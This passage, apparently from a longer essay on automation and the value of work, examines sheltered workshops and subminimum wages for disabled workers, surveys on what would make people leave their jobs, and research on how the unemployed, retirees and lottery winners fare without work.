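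If the employer measures honestly, the woman earns exactly what her output is worth on the market, so nobody can call her wage charity disguised as work. Yet many disabled people find this wage insulting. If the insurance firm applied the same formula to its clerk, with the machine as the standard, it would pay him about $3,000 a year, or $1.50 an hour. Few people would think this restored his dignity. Opponents of make-work object to wages that exceed the value of the output, but a wage that matches that value can be at least as demeaning.

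### Are people better off in ordinary jobs?

Disabled people earn far more in ordinary jobs than in sheltered workshops. The National Disability Rights Network put typical earnings at about $175 a month in workshops and $456 a week in ordinary jobs. Some of that gap reflects shorter hours and lower output. But *Research on Competitive Integrated and Sheltered Employment*, a research summary from the University of North Texas, reports that people with autism or intellectual disabilities earn more in ordinary jobs even after allowing for the full range of possible workshop earnings.

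Germann and Resch cite four studies, published between 1996 and 2023, in which people in separate settings had lower quality of life, self-determination, self-esteem and job satisfaction than people in ordinary workplaces. These comparisons are hard to interpret because people who find and keep ordinary jobs tend to need less support. Switzerland, for example, only admits people to its reintegration programmes if they have at least half the working capacity of a non-disabled person. Several of the workers Germann and Resch interviewed had come to the workshop after failing in ordinary jobs.

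A 1990 study by Jiranek and Kirby partly avoids the problem by comparing people with similar levels of intellectual disability. Those in ordinary jobs were significantly more satisfied, according to *Organizational Context and Satisfaction of Basic Needs of Workers with Intellectual Disability* (Fajardo-Castro, Martínez-Tur and colleagues, 2024). But the paper also cites research in which working with non-disabled colleagues made some people feel isolated. In a Swiss programme for people with mental illness, supported employment led to much better work outcomes than sheltered employment, but quality of life was no different.

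The largest matched comparison is Cimera's *Does being in sheltered workshops improve the employment outcomes of supported employees* (2011). Cimera took 4,904 Americans with intellectual disabilities who were in workshops when they applied for help finding a supported job, and matched each with an applicant outside the workshops who had the same diagnoses and gender.

| Outcome | In a workshop when they applied | Not in a workshop |
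|---|---|---|
| Found an ordinary job | 59.6% | 60.4% |
| Weekly pay of those who found one | $118.55 | $137.20 |
| Weekly hours of those who found one | 22.4 | 24.8 |
| Cost of services per applicant | $7,895 | $4,543 |

Cimera concluded that workshops do not prepare people for ordinary employment. The results suggest this but do not prove it, because the workshop group was seven years older on average and Cimera could not match people on how severe their disabilities were. If the workshop group needed more support, an equal rate of employment might mean that the workshops had helped. The comparison also leaves out everyone who never tried to leave a workshop, and Cimera did not measure happiness.

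The evidence on pay is strong, and the evidence on self-esteem and quality of life is suggestive. How people are treated also matters, in workshops and ordinary jobs alike. Research that Germann and Resch review found that workshop workers, like other workers, want support from their managers, some control over their tasks and a chance to progress. They were least satisfied where they had little say and few prospects. This fits Soffia and colleagues' finding that bad managers can make even useful work feel useless. A well-run workshop may therefore suit someone better than a supermarket job in which nobody talks to him, even though ordinary jobs have better results on average.

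### Ending the low wage

In December 2024 the Department of Labor proposed to stop issuing new certificates and end existing ones within three years. The law allows certificates only to the extent that they are "necessary to prevent curtailment of opportunities for employment", and the department argued that disabled people no longer needed them to find work. The proposal drew more than 17,000 comments. Supporters called the low wage discriminatory, while opponents warned that workshops would close and leave some people with nothing to do.

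The department withdrew the proposal on 7 July 2025. The Department of Labor's *Employment of Workers With Disabilities Under Section 14(c)* (2025) argued that only Congress could abolish the certificates, because Congress had written that the department "shall" provide for them. It also argued that some workers must need the certificates, since tens of thousands still worked under them. That inference is weak, because the number of people working under certificates doesn't show how many could find another job. Nine senators objected to the withdrawal, writing that the low wage denied disabled people equal opportunity (Van Hollen, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

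The number of workers on subminimum-wage certificates is falling anyway. Employers reported about 424,000 in 2001 and 40,579 in 2024. *Cotton bill would drop pre-employment requirements for young adults entering subminimum wage* (Walsh, 2026) reports that 582 certificates covered about 31,270 workers by June 2026. These numbers come from employers' applications, and the Department of Labor's *Certificate Holders* warns that they are not a census.

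State laws account for part of the decline. Vermont closed its last workshop in 2002, and New Hampshire banned subminimum wages in 2015. Illinois passed a ban in January 2025 that takes effect in 2030, and Capitol News Illinois counted it as the nineteenth state to act. New America's *The Transition to Competitive Integrated Employment* (2025) counts twenty, including states that have not fully ended the practice. Georgia's Dignity and Pay Act has required at least half of the federal minimum wage since July 2026 and will end the use of certificates in July 2027, as Reed Smith's *Georgia Enacts Dignity and Pay Act Prohibiting Subminimum Wage for Workers* explains.

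Some federal politicians, by contrast, want to make it easier for disabled people to take jobs below the minimum wage. At present, those aged 24 or under must first go through career counselling and other services. In July 2026 Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced a bill that would drop these requirements for anyone aged 18 or over who chooses such a job.

Yin and colleagues studied fifteen states that had banned the subminimum wage. Within two years of a ban taking effect, the number of people on certificates fell by about 2,000 per state, but they found no sign that fewer disabled people had jobs. Yin told Disability Scoop that workers "do not disappear from the labor force" (*These Places Banned Subminimum Wage. Here's What Happened to Workers with Disabilities*, 2026). Income from welfare fell by about 12 per cent.

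The data cannot show whether the workshop workers found other jobs. Suppose a state has 300,000 disabled people of working age, 2,000 of whom work in workshops. If all 2,000 lost their jobs and never worked again, the employment rate among disabled people would fall by less than one percentage point. That is too small to detect, because the researchers' estimate of employment has a margin of error of about five points either way. The researchers also could not follow individual workers to see who found a job and who was left without one. Yin and colleagues recognise both problems and say that the people with the greatest difficulties may have lost structured work altogether.

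A separate study of New Hampshire and Maryland focused on people aged 18 to 45 with cognitive disabilities, who were much more likely to be affected. Its researchers told Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the share working, training or looking for work rose by 4.7 percentage points. The rise in employment alone was not statistically significant, so some of these people may have looked for jobs without finding them.

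These results are evidence against predictions of mass unemployment among disabled people, but the parents of a man with severe disabilities can't tell from them how he will spend his days if his workshop closes.

### Segregation or company?

The National Disability Rights Network calls sheltered workshops a new way of warehousing people who would once have lived in institutions, and its summary ends, "Separate is still not equal." It argues that separation hides disabled people from everyone else, confirms low expectations of them and makes abuse easier.

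Its main example of abuse is Henry's Turkey Service, a company in Iowa. Up to sixty men with intellectual disabilities lived in a cockroach-infested former school and worked in a meat-processing plant. They took home an average of 41 cents an hour for the same work for which their colleagues earned $9 to $12. The company was also their landlord and received their Social Security payments on their behalf. The case became public in 2009, and Ruppel reports that it did much to turn opinion against the low wage.

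But the men at Henry's worked beside non-disabled people, not in a sheltered workshop, and the section 14(c) formula would have given them the full wage if they worked at the same speed. They were easy to exploit because one company controlled their pay, housing and benefits and restricted their contact with outsiders. Gulf citizens in public jobs also depend on a single employer for their pay and housing, though on far better terms.

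Some workers and families, however, support the workshops. City Journal's *Trump Just Saved Thousands of Disabled Americans Jobs*, an opinion piece in favour of certificates, quotes a ProPublica reporter who was surprised in 2022 by how strongly disabled adults and their families in Missouri supported theirs. Many were grateful for the jobs and said little about the pay.

Workers' gratitude for sheltered jobs is weak evidence that the jobs are good when the workers have few other options. Germann and Resch cite research in which most adults with intellectual disabilities who had recently started in a workshop would have preferred a job outside. Fajardo-Castro and colleagues cite other research in which many disabled people preferred separate settings, perhaps because they did not trust the support they would get elsewhere. Both groups may be judging correctly. Someone who expects a job coach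 to stop coming after two visits has a good reason to stay in a separate setting.

Hugo Dwyer, who runs VOR, a group that wants to keep certificates, told Disability Scoop that workshops suit people who can do more than a day programme requires but whom even a patient employer would struggle to accommodate. Day programmes offer supervised activities but no job. They can give people routine and company, two of Jahoda's benefits of work, but it is harder to see how they could make people feel that others rely on them. If someone's only options are a workshop and a day programme, comparing the workshop with an ordinary job is irrelevant.

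The Swiss interviews show what a worker might lose. One said, "It makes me proud to know that I worked during the day." Another was proud of the weight of pasta he had produced, and a third was proud to see the products in a shop. The workers were pleased that supervisors trusted them and that everyone, including the managers, used first names. They mentioned the sale of the products more than anything else, and one man contrasted his job with making something "you can't sell afterwards".

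Yet when asked what they tell friends and family about their work, the workers said they make pasta or pastry, and most avoided mentioning the workshop. One woman had lost friends who asked why she needed disability benefits if she could work. The workers had gained self-respect from their jobs but did not expect the workshop to improve their standing.

This evidence comes from ten volunteers whom a supervisor had invited, in a workshop whose owner helped fund the research. It cannot show how workshop workers in general feel, but, like the Austrian job guarantee, it suggests that people can be proud of their work in a place that exists for their benefit.

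### What makes a workshop degrading?

The Swiss workers did not much mind their low pay, though it is the most obvious answer. They accepted that they produced less than ordinary workers, and they could take a day off when they felt ill. They also had disability benefits to live on, and one regarded his wage as pocket money. Low pay is much worse for someone who has to live on it, or who sees a colleague get more for the same number of boxes.

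A subminimum wage can also be insulting whatever the amount. Other American workers cannot agree to work for less than the minimum wage, because the courts have held that employers could use their stronger position to make people give up the right. Section 14(c) workers are an exception to a rule that protects nearly everyone else. The American Association of People with Disabilities says that disabled people "deserve the dignity of a fair wage", and this exception seems to be the best reason for that claim. Cotton's bill would let adults choose the lower wage, but it contains no explanation of why disabled people need less protection from a bad bargain.

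Benefit rules complicate this because they may be keeping the wage low. Jennifer Lewis, who runs a charity in Arkansas with 42 workers on a certificate, told Walsh that some families prefer workshops partly because higher earnings can endanger a person's Medicaid support.

Separation is less clearly degrading. The Swiss workers liked being in a place where nobody looked down on them, and some disabled people are lonely in ordinary jobs. Separation becomes degrading when people have nowhere else to go. People don't usually call a choir for blind singers segregation, because its members can also sing elsewhere.

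Many people stay in sheltered workshops instead of moving to ordinary jobs. The National Disability Rights Network counted three people in separate day programmes for every one in an ordinary job. The University of North Texas cites research suggesting that the longer people stay in a workshop, the less likely they are to leave. Long stays may not be the cause, since the people who can leave most easily probably leave first. Some people do leave, including a man named Johnny, who got a job at a car wash after three years with Lewis's charity.

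Calling sheltered work "training" makes it worse to be stuck there. Staff can tell a woman of 25 that packing boxes will prepare her for a proper job, and still be telling her so at 50, after half her life of hearing that she is not ready. If the workshop had offered her a permanent job, as the Perkins Institute did for blind people, she might have been bored, but she would not have had to see herself as a trainee who never qualified. The objection to hiding the clerk's subsidy applies here too.

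The subsidy itself does not seem to degrade people. The National Disability Rights Network, which strongly condemns workshops, wants governments to give tax incentives to employers who hire disabled people in ordinary workplaces at comparable wages. Yin and colleagues suggest wage subsidies like Sweden's, which lower the employer's cost without lowering the worker's pay. Kavka defended subsidised jobs of this kind. These proposals have the same structure as the clerk's subsidy, and their supporters present them as the respectful alternative to a wage that matches output. If the make-work objection were right about subsidies in general, people who care about disabled workers' dignity should prefer the $4 wage.

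Working slowly or making something simple does not seem degrading either, provided somebody buys the product, as shoppers buy the Swiss workers' pasta.

### Where the comparison with automation fails

Employers and officials have judged disabled people in workshops to be less able than other people, and much of the stigma comes from that comparison. If a machine can check claims better than any human, a clerk's failure to match it doesn't set him apart from other people. People do not think less of a man because he is slower than a car. Automation on a large enough scale would put everyone in the same position, which would make it hard to look down on anyone for being less able than a machine.

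This is a reason to expect preserved jobs to carry less stigma than sheltered ones, but only once automation is widespread. If machines replace clerks while nurses and electricians are still in demand, clerks will belong to a minority whom employers no longer want, and other people may well decide that they should have chosen better careers. The clerks' position would then be closer to that of workshop workers.

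Critics of workshops also argue that employers underestimate disabled people, many of whom could do ordinary jobs with the right help. Where that is true, the workshop rests on a mistake that should be corrected. The clerk cannot use this argument, because the machine really is better at checking forms, and coaching or better access would not change that.

Supported employment moves disabled people out of sheltered workshops and into the ordinary workforce. A clerk displaced by automation could retrain and join that workforce now, but he may not have that option if machines can do most jobs. The ordinary workplace might then itself consist of people in subsidised jobs. Integration would still give disabled people equal treatment and the company of others, but it would no longer show that an employer needed them.

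## What do people say they want from work?

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports on a summer 2026 survey of 8,234 working-age adults, about 2,000 each from the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. They answered a question much like the clerk's choice between keeping his job on a subsidy and taking the same money in cash.

The polling organisation More in Common ran the survey. Google DeepMind supported it, and Julian Jacobs works both there and at the University of Oxford. An AI company has an interest in how people feel about losing their jobs to AI, but Jacobs's conclusion that a guaranteed income may not make up for a lost job is not good publicity for such a company. The Indian respondents answered online and 77 per cent of them had degrees, so they are not typical of Indian workers.

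### Four motives

Jacobs sorted workers into four groups by how important they said eight features of a job were to them. Two features concerned money (pay and benefits), three concerned purpose (personal fulfilment, learning and contributing to society), two concerned community, and one was status or recognition. Each worker went into the group whose features they rated highest on average. A third were intrinsically motivated, meaning they rated purpose highest. Money came first for 26 per cent, community for 23 per cent and status for 17 per cent.

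These figures make money look less important than it is. Of the 6,224 workers in the four groups, 2,000 gave their highest score to two or three motives, and Jacobs put them in whichever of the tied groups had the rarer score. For example, a nurse who says that pay, benefits and all three purpose features are very important to her counts as intrinsically motivated, because fewer people give full marks to purpose than to pay. This rule makes Jacobs's later comparisons with the money group more cautious, but some people in the other groups care about pay just as much.

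In Verasight's *Most Americans say they work mainly for the money* (2025), a survey that directly asked 1,000 people why they go to work, 55 per cent said to make money and 17 per cent said they liked their status there. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can take a job for the wage and come to value the social contact, as Jahoda's theory predicts.

Motives differed more between countries than between rich and poor. Money was the main motive for 38 per cent of American workers but only 19 per cent of Danish ones, who have a more generous welfare state. Purpose was the main motive for 32 per cent of workers in low-income households and 34 per cent in high-income ones. This similarity supports the intrinsic-value view, because it counts against the idea that only comfortable professionals are secure enough to care about meaning.

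Earlier evidence varied more by occupation. *Non-financial employment commitment*, which used 2005 surveys of 43,440 people in 31 countries, found that managers and professionals valued paid work for its own sake more than blue-collar workers did. Both findings could be right, since someone who packs boxes may care more about purpose than pay and still find little purpose in the job.

### An offer to quit

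Jacobs also asked workers to imagine being offered a guaranteed income for leaving their job, with their health care and pension protected. The first offer was 60 per cent of their current salary. Each time they refused, the offer rose by ten percentage points, up to 120 per cent.

Slightly more than half of workers had accepted by the time the offer reached 80 per cent of salary. This rose to about 65 per cent at 90 per cent of salary and about 75 per cent at full salary. Raising the offer to 120 per cent persuaded only another 5 per cent, so a fifth of workers refused every offer. The share who refused was 21 per cent among low earners, 18 per cent among middle earners and 22 per cent among high earners.

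The clerk's cash offer is the same as Jacobs's offer of full salary. If clerks answered like everyone else, three in four would take the money and one in four would keep the job. That result supports the post-work view for most people and the intrinsic-value view for the rest. It is also a reason for a government to let each clerk choose, since most would rather have the cash than a preserved job.

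The survey may overstate how attached people are to their jobs. Nobody could show that they would leave for less than 60 per cent, and anyone who guessed that the offers would rise had a reason to hold out. Some people may have refused because they expected a pay rise, although Jacobs found that workers under 30, who have the most pay rises ahead of them, asked for the least. Others may have doubted that the payments would last.

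People also lose nothing by turning down imaginary money, as Jacobs acknowledges. The refugees who gave up real money to keep tallying their neighbours' activities are better evidence of attachment to work, though they had far less else to do than an office worker in Copenhagen.

The table shows how the answers varied by motive. The last two columns come from a separate question, which asked people how they would spend their time if they lost their job and received a basic income. They could choose several activities.

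| Main motive | Payment at which half would leave | Refused even 120% of salary | Would volunteer or care for others | Would seek paid work or start a business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 90% of salary | 23% | 57% | 46% |
| Money | 80% | 14% | 46% | 39% |
| Community | 80% | 17% | 51% | 46% |
| Status | 70% | 17% | 45% | 55% |

Workers who cared most about purpose were the most attached to their jobs, as the intrinsic-value view predicts, but half of them would still leave for less than their full salary. The groups differed fairly little. One in seven people who put money first would refuse 120 per cent of their salary to do nothing, so they must value something else about their jobs. Although Danes were half as likely as Americans to put money first, 17.9 per cent of workers in each country refused every offer.

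Workers who cared about status were the most willing to give up their jobs in exchange for an income. Jacobs suggests that many of them would use the income to look for a more prestigious job or start a business, and the last column supports this.

Workers who thought AI was likely to replace them asked for less money to leave. For each standard deviation increase in perceived threat, the amount they asked for fell by about 2 percentage points of salary among people who put money first, 3.4 among those who put purpose first and 4.0 among those who put community first. Gans's model predicts something similar, because a worker who no longer makes a difference has less to lose by leaving. But a guaranteed income also looks better to anyone who expects to lose their job. If Gans's explanation were the main one, the purpose group should have reacted most strongly.

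### A formula for the price of leaving

Jacobs gives a formula for the smallest payment that would make a worker willing to stop:

```
T* = M + (β_I/α)(I_W − I_NW) + (β_C/α)(C_W − C_NW) + (β_S/α)(S_W − S_NW)
```

The payment equals the worker's pay plus the money value of the purpose, community and status they would lose by leaving. The subscripts W and NW mean "in work" and "not in work". The table gives each term an invented value for the clerk, with purpose, community and status scored out of ten.

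| Term | Meaning | The clerk |
|---|---|---|
| M | His pay | $30,000 |
| α | How much an extra $1,000 a year adds to his wellbeing | 2 points |
| I_W − I_NW | Purpose in the job, minus purpose without it | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| β_I | How much each unit of purpose adds to his wellbeing | 3 points |
| C_W − C_NW | Community in the job, minus community without it | 7 − 6 = 1 |
| β_C | How much each unit of community adds | 2 points |
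| S_W − S_NW | Status in the job, minus status without it | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| β_S | How much each unit of status adds | 1 point |

The clerk would lose 2 × 3 = 6 points of wellbeing from purpose if he left. Since $1,000 is worth 2 points to him, he would need $3,000 to make up for that loss. He would need another $1,000 for the loss of community and $1,000 for the loss of status. Added to his $30,000 salary, that comes to $35,000. In Jacobs's survey, he would refuse 110 per cent of his salary ($33,000) and accept 120 per cent ($36,000).

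His options outside the job matter as much as the job itself. If visiting patients at the hospital raised his purpose score without the job from 4 to 8, he would gain purpose by leaving, the payment would fall to $29,000, and he would take the cash offer. In these terms, Desmond's argument for a right to contribute is that the state should raise the NW scores.

The make-work objection concerns the W scores. Suppose the clerk learns that his job exists only for his sake, and his purpose and status at work fall to what they would be without the job. Then he would lose only his colleagues' company if the job ended, and $31,000 would be enough to compensate him.

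Money matters less to someone who already has plenty of it. If an extra $1,000 added only 1 point to the clerk's wellbeing, he would want twice as much, $40,000, to give up the same attachments.

The formula has no term for free time or the unpleasant side of work, so it implies that someone who cares only about pay would leave only for their full salary. But half of the workers who put money first would leave for 80 per cent. Jacobs puts the other benefits and drawbacks of work into an error term, but a gap this large and consistent is unlikely to be random. Most people would presumably give up some income to avoid the commute, the boredom and the boss. If the clerk valued his free time at $10,000 a year, he would leave for $25,000, or 83 per cent of his salary. Any estimate of the benefits of work besides pay has to subtract these drawbacks, which is a point in favour of the post-work view.

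### Leaving a job and leaving work

Jacobs asked about people's present jobs. Other surveys ask whether people would want to work at all, and the answers look quite different.

Since 1973, the General Social Survey has asked Americans whether they would go on working if they had enough money to live as comfortably as they liked for the rest of their lives (the *richwork* question). In 2024, 872 respondents, about 65 per cent, said they would continue, and 461 said they would stop. The share who would continue was 69 per cent in 1973, 77 per cent in 1980 and 72 per cent in 2018. It fell to 62 per cent in 2021, perhaps because of the pandemic or because people could answer online, and has been about 65 per cent since.

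The longest-running cross-national series comes from the International Social Survey Programme, a network of national research teams. In 1989, 1997, 2005 and 2015, its members asked people how far they agreed that they "would enjoy having a paid job" even if they did not need the money, and the 2025 questionnaire also includes the question (ISSP, 2024). When the European Social Survey used the same statement in 26 countries in 2010, about 55 per cent of employees agreed and 25 per cent disagreed.

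Roughly two-thirds of Americans and more than half of European employees say they would want to work even if they didn't need the money. Yet three-quarters of Jacobs's workers would leave their job if they could keep their full salary. These answers can be consistent because people asked about work in general can imagine any work they like. A woman who wants to leave a call centre for good and open a bakery could give both.

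Both results support the intrinsic-value view to the extent that people want some kind of work. They support the case for preserving automatable jobs much less, because most people seem attached to work they would choose, and a subsidy to an insurance company preserves a clerk's current job whether or not the clerk would choose it.

Jacobs's payment also differs from a basic income, because workers get it only if they leave their job. Someone who would give up their job for a salary might well keep the job if they could have both. The survey therefore cannot predict how many people would stop working if a government introduced a basic income.

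### Do other people need jobs?

In December 2025, Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, published a poll of 12,000 Americans by Blue Rose Research. The firm asked them to imagine a world in which robots and AI did almost all paid work, Ramamurti explains in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. Chan and colleagues report that 67 per cent said people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. Younger people and non-voters were the most likely to welcome being free to pursue their interests, but fewer than 30 per cent of them did.

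The statement behind the 67 per cent figure combines two claims. Someone who thinks that jobs give people purpose, but that everyone has dignity whether or not they work, has no way to say so. A poll also cannot show whether unemployed people have less worth, only how many people think they do.

A poll can provide evidence about standing, though. If two-thirds of the clerk's neighbours believe that people need jobs to have dignity, many of them will probably think less of him for taking the cash, which would make the belief partly self-fulfilling. This is a difficulty for the post-work view, at least until attitudes change, even if the clerk is happy at home.

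It is also easier to say that people need jobs than to say "I would keep mine". The two polls covered different people and asked different questions, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, the contrast is striking: many Americans think jobs are essential to purpose and dignity, yet most workers in Jacobs's survey would give up theirs for less than they earn now. Some people may trust themselves to use free time well and doubt that others would, which need not be hypocritical. A 60-year-old woman with grandchildren nearby may rightly think that she could do without her job and that her 22-year-old neighbour could not. But a government that designed a job guarantee around the view that people need jobs might find that the people it meant to help preferred the money.

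In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), 54 per cent of 6,594 Americans wanted the government to make sure there were new jobs for workers displaced by AI, and only 17 per cent wanted it to give people money directly. Support for the jobs was 51 per cent among Trump voters and 57 per cent among Harris voters. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, dismisses the report as Democratic Party messaging because the report ends by testing which arguments about AI win votes for Democrats. That is a fair description of the report's purpose, but it does not show that the figures are wrong.

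The wording is a bigger problem, as it was in the surveys about useless jobs. Respondents chose between "good-paying jobs" and money to meet "basic needs". Anyone who wanted the higher income would have chosen the jobs, even if they didn't care about working. A fairer question would have offered the same income with or without a job, as the clerk's choice does.

The Pew Research Center asked a more relevant question in a May 2017 survey of 4,135 American adults. It found that 58 per cent would support a federal programme that paid people to do tasks even if machines could do them faster and more cheaply. Pew told people that machines would be better at the tasks, so the result counts against the idea that the public finds such pay insulting. But 60 per cent favoured a guaranteed income if machines took over many jobs, so at least 18 per cent supported both policies. Because Pew asked about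 each policy separately, the survey doesn't show which one people would choose.

They also don't show whether people would want these jobs for themselves. In *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce*, Change Research's report on an April 2026 poll of 2,702 voters, an electrician wrote that his job was safe for 10 to 20 years but that eventually "even I won't be essential". A programme could replace his income by paying him to wire houses that a robot could wire faster, but if he fears not being needed, it would do little to ease that fear.

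### How far do the answers depend on the society?

People's attachment to work varies considerably between countries. According to King's College London's *What the world thinks about work*, people in the United Kingdom were the least likely of 24 nationalities to say work was important in their lives. In Jacobs's survey, British workers were also the most willing to leave their jobs. These differences fit Cholbi's claim that the desire for work is an adaptive preference.

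A generous welfare state does not seem to make people less willing to work. Turunen's *Commitment to employment and organisation* compared employees in Finland, Germany, Great Britain, Spain and Sweden in 2005 and found commitment to employment highest in Sweden. If people wanted jobs mainly because they feared poverty, one might expect commitment to be lower where welfare is generous.

The American series is the best evidence that the wish to work lasts. Between 1973 and 2024, the share who would go on working never fell below 60 per cent, although jobs changed enormously. But Cholbi's point applies to these answers too, since nearly everyone who gave them had grown up expecting to earn a living. Chan and colleagues expect that large changes in employment will eventually alter attitudes to work, but that the old attitudes will persist as long as some people have jobs and others do not.

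Jahoda's theory also suggests that if people do not take jobs for the latent benefits, they may not notice those benefits until they lose them. Some of the three-quarters who would accept the cash might therefore regret it, so supporters of the intrinsic-value view can discount the survey result that most weakens their case. But people who have worked full-time since leaving school may also underestimate how well they would live with years of secure free time, because they have not experienced it as lottery winners and pensioners have.

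## How do people fare when they do not need to work?

Some people already live much as the clerk would if he took the cash. Chan and colleagues compare pensioners and lottery winners with unemployed people and with spouses who live on a partner's income. No group matches the clerk exactly, but comparing them helps separate the harm of losing work from the harms that often come with it, such as poverty and shame.

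### Unemployment

People who lose their jobs become less satisfied with their lives, and their mental health suffers. The best evidence comes from plant closures, because a factory that closes dismisses all its workers, regardless of how happy or healthy they were. According to Chan and colleagues, the harm is greater than the loss of income can explain, and it grows the longer people are out of work.

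In a Danish study of plant closures, the risk of death was 79 per cent higher in the year people lost their jobs and still 11 per cent higher twenty years later. Suicide, alcohol-related illness and traffic accidents became more common. Few people of working age die in any one year, so even a 79 per cent increase means a small number of extra deaths. Poverty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Denmark has a generous welfare state.

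Money still matters a great deal. Plant closures raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones, who have stronger safety nets. In an Australian study of unemployed people, financial strain was the best predictor of poor wellbeing. Lacking three of Jahoda's latent benefits (status, time structure and collective purpose) also predicted it, but lacking social contact or regular activity did not. A clerk who kept his full income would therefore avoid some of the harm found in these studies.

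Unemployed people rate their lives much lower than employed people do, but their daily mood often differs less. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) describes earlier research in which long-term unemployed Germans felt sadder than employed people when both were doing the same thing. But the unemployed spent more of the day on things that people enjoy more than work, so their average mood was about the same.

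Defenders of the post-work view can cite the mood results, while defenders of the intrinsic-value view can cite the satisfaction results. If an unemployed man's days are about as pleasant as those of his employed neighbour, his low satisfaction score probably reflects how he judges himself.

### Unemployed people who become pensioners

Hetschko and colleagues studied how life satisfaction changes when unemployed people reach retirement. They used a German survey that interviews about 20,000 people every year, and followed people aged 50 or over from their last year before retirement into their first year as pensioners. The unemployed group had been out of work for at least two years. Everyone rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10.

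| | Retired from a job | Retired from long-term unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | about 2,100 | 696 |
| Satisfaction before retirement | 7.17 | 6.12 |
| Satisfaction after retirement | 7.16 | 6.47 |
| Change in average income | −3.3% | +6.2% |

People who retired from jobs were as satisfied as before, although their days had changed completely. Unemployed people became more satisfied on average when they retired, although they still had no job and only slightly more money. This rise remained after accounting for changes in income, health and family life. Among the unemployed, 43 per cent reported higher satisfaction after retiring and 27 per cent reported lower satisfaction.

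Retirement closed about a third of the gap between the groups. Most of the rest probably existed before the unemployment. Among people the researchers could observe three years before retirement, when all had jobs, those who would later be unemployed scored 6.31 and the others scored 7.29.

Hetschko and colleagues explain the rise with a theory by the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, in which people's wellbeing depends on how well they meet the expectations for their social group. Germans expect a healthy 59-year-old to have a job, but do not expect this of a pensioner. An unemployed man who retires spends his week as he did before, but he can now tell people he is retired. The gain was also clearer among men, who probably face a stronger expectation to earn.

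Jahoda's theory does not easily explain this. Of her five latent benefits of work, retirement improves only an unemployed person's status. It does not give them a timetable, colleagues, a shared purpose or tasks to do. Hetschko and colleagues conclude that these four do not matter much in the long run, since people returned to the level of satisfaction they had reported while employed.

That conclusion goes too far. The people in the study were near the end of their careers, and those the researchers had observed in their last jobs were hardly more satisfied while employed (6.31) than while unemployed (6.25). Someone who loses a job at 30 may miss its routine and company much more.

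The rise has other possible explanations. Pensioners no longer have to look for work, but this is probably not the main reason. The researchers accounted for job searches, and for most of the period German rules let unemployed people over 58 draw benefits without having to accept job offers. Security is a more plausible explanation, because a pension lasts for life and pensioners do not have to keep proving that they deserve it.

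Hetschko and colleagues also suggest that hope is part of why unemployment hurts. People adapt to widowhood better than to unemployment, perhaps because an unemployed person can always imagine getting a job and so never gets used to being without one. If so, telling clerks frankly that machines have permanently taken over their work might hurt them less than years of retraining for jobs that never appear.

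The finding suggests that the government could cheaply improve the cash offer for an older clerk, say one aged 61, by paying him the $30,000 as an early pension. His neighbours would probably respect a pensioner more than a man on benefits, and nobody would have to deceive him or them. This would not work for a clerk of 35, because his neighbours would still expect him to find a job.

### If most people stopped working together

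If unemployed people suffer partly because they are breaking the norm of working, they should suffer less when many others break it too. Hetschko and colleagues cite research in Britain, Australia, South Africa and Germany that found a smaller wellbeing gap between employed and unemployed people where unemployment was higher. Another study used local votes on cutting unemployment benefits to measure the strength of the work ethic, and found a smaller gap where the work ethic was weaker.

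In a town where three-quarters of adults lived on a basic income, having no job would hardly make anyone stand out. The harm people suffer today from being jobless might then be a poor guide to life after automation. This is probably the best empirical argument for the post-work view.

The shame of unemployment is also an argument against preserving jobs on a large scale. A government that keeps clerks employed to spare them that shame also maintains the expectation to work that causes it. Each preserved job may help the person who has it while making life slightly harder for people without one.

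But the research compares places where unemployment was somewhat higher or lower, and in all of them most people who wanted work had it. The pattern may not hold when hardly anyone works. Marienthal came closer to that, and the community as a whole became apathetic, though its people were also poor.

Unemployment causes harms besides shame. Chan and colleagues note that job loss raised the risk of death more where local unemployment was high, even though the psychological harm tends to be smaller there. People who still have jobs can also become less happy when others around them lose theirs, perhaps because they feel insecure or guilty, or are afraid to leave a job they dislike.

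### Retirement by choice and by force

Most retirees do well. In large American surveys, over 90 per cent say they are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people through retirement, about 70 per cent hardly changed, 25 per cent dipped and then recovered, and 5 per cent improved steadily, often after leaving stressful jobs. No group got permanently worse, although the study included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring.

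Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees feel they were forced to stop working, for example by an employer, an illness or a relative's need for care. They report worse physical and mental health than people who retired willingly, even after researchers control for health, income and the kind of job they had. Chan and colleagues conclude that having a choice matters more than whether people work. But people who retire willingly may have more to retire to, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from choice.

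Retirement does harm that satisfaction scores don't measure. Countries set different pension ages, and researchers have used these differences to show that retiring early weakens memory and other mental abilities. Studies within the United States and Britain found the same, and the decline is worse for men. If minds need the exercise that jobs provide, a population that stopped working at 25 might lose more mental ability than one that stops at 65.

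Retirees also lose a little of their sense of purpose on average, but people leaving low-status or physically hard jobs often gain some. Preserving jobs would probably help those people least.

Volunteering seems to restore some of what retirees lose. Older people who volunteer have better mental abilities and more purpose in life, and the benefits appear at about one hour a week and grow little beyond two. Healthy, sociable people are more likely to volunteer, which may exaggerate the effect. Still, if an hour or two is close to enough, the clerk could replace what his job gave him without spending forty hours a week at the hospital. This helps Desmond's case for a right to contribute, because a society could much more easily offer everyone two useful hours a week than a full-time job.

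### Lottery winners

In studies of American and Swedish lottery winners, 85 to 89 per cent kept working. The average prize was just under $400,000 in the Swedish study and $7.2 million in one of the American studies. A prize of $400,000 might yield $16,000 a year, so many Swedish winners still needed a wage. The American winners are better evidence, because those who kept working had won $5.2 million on average.

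A larger share of the lottery winners kept working than the 65 per cent of Americans who told the General Social Survey that they would do so if they were rich. Surveys may therefore understate people's attachment to work, although lottery players are not typical of the population. The winners who kept working tended to have rewarding jobs or see work as central to their identity. Older winners were more likely to stop.

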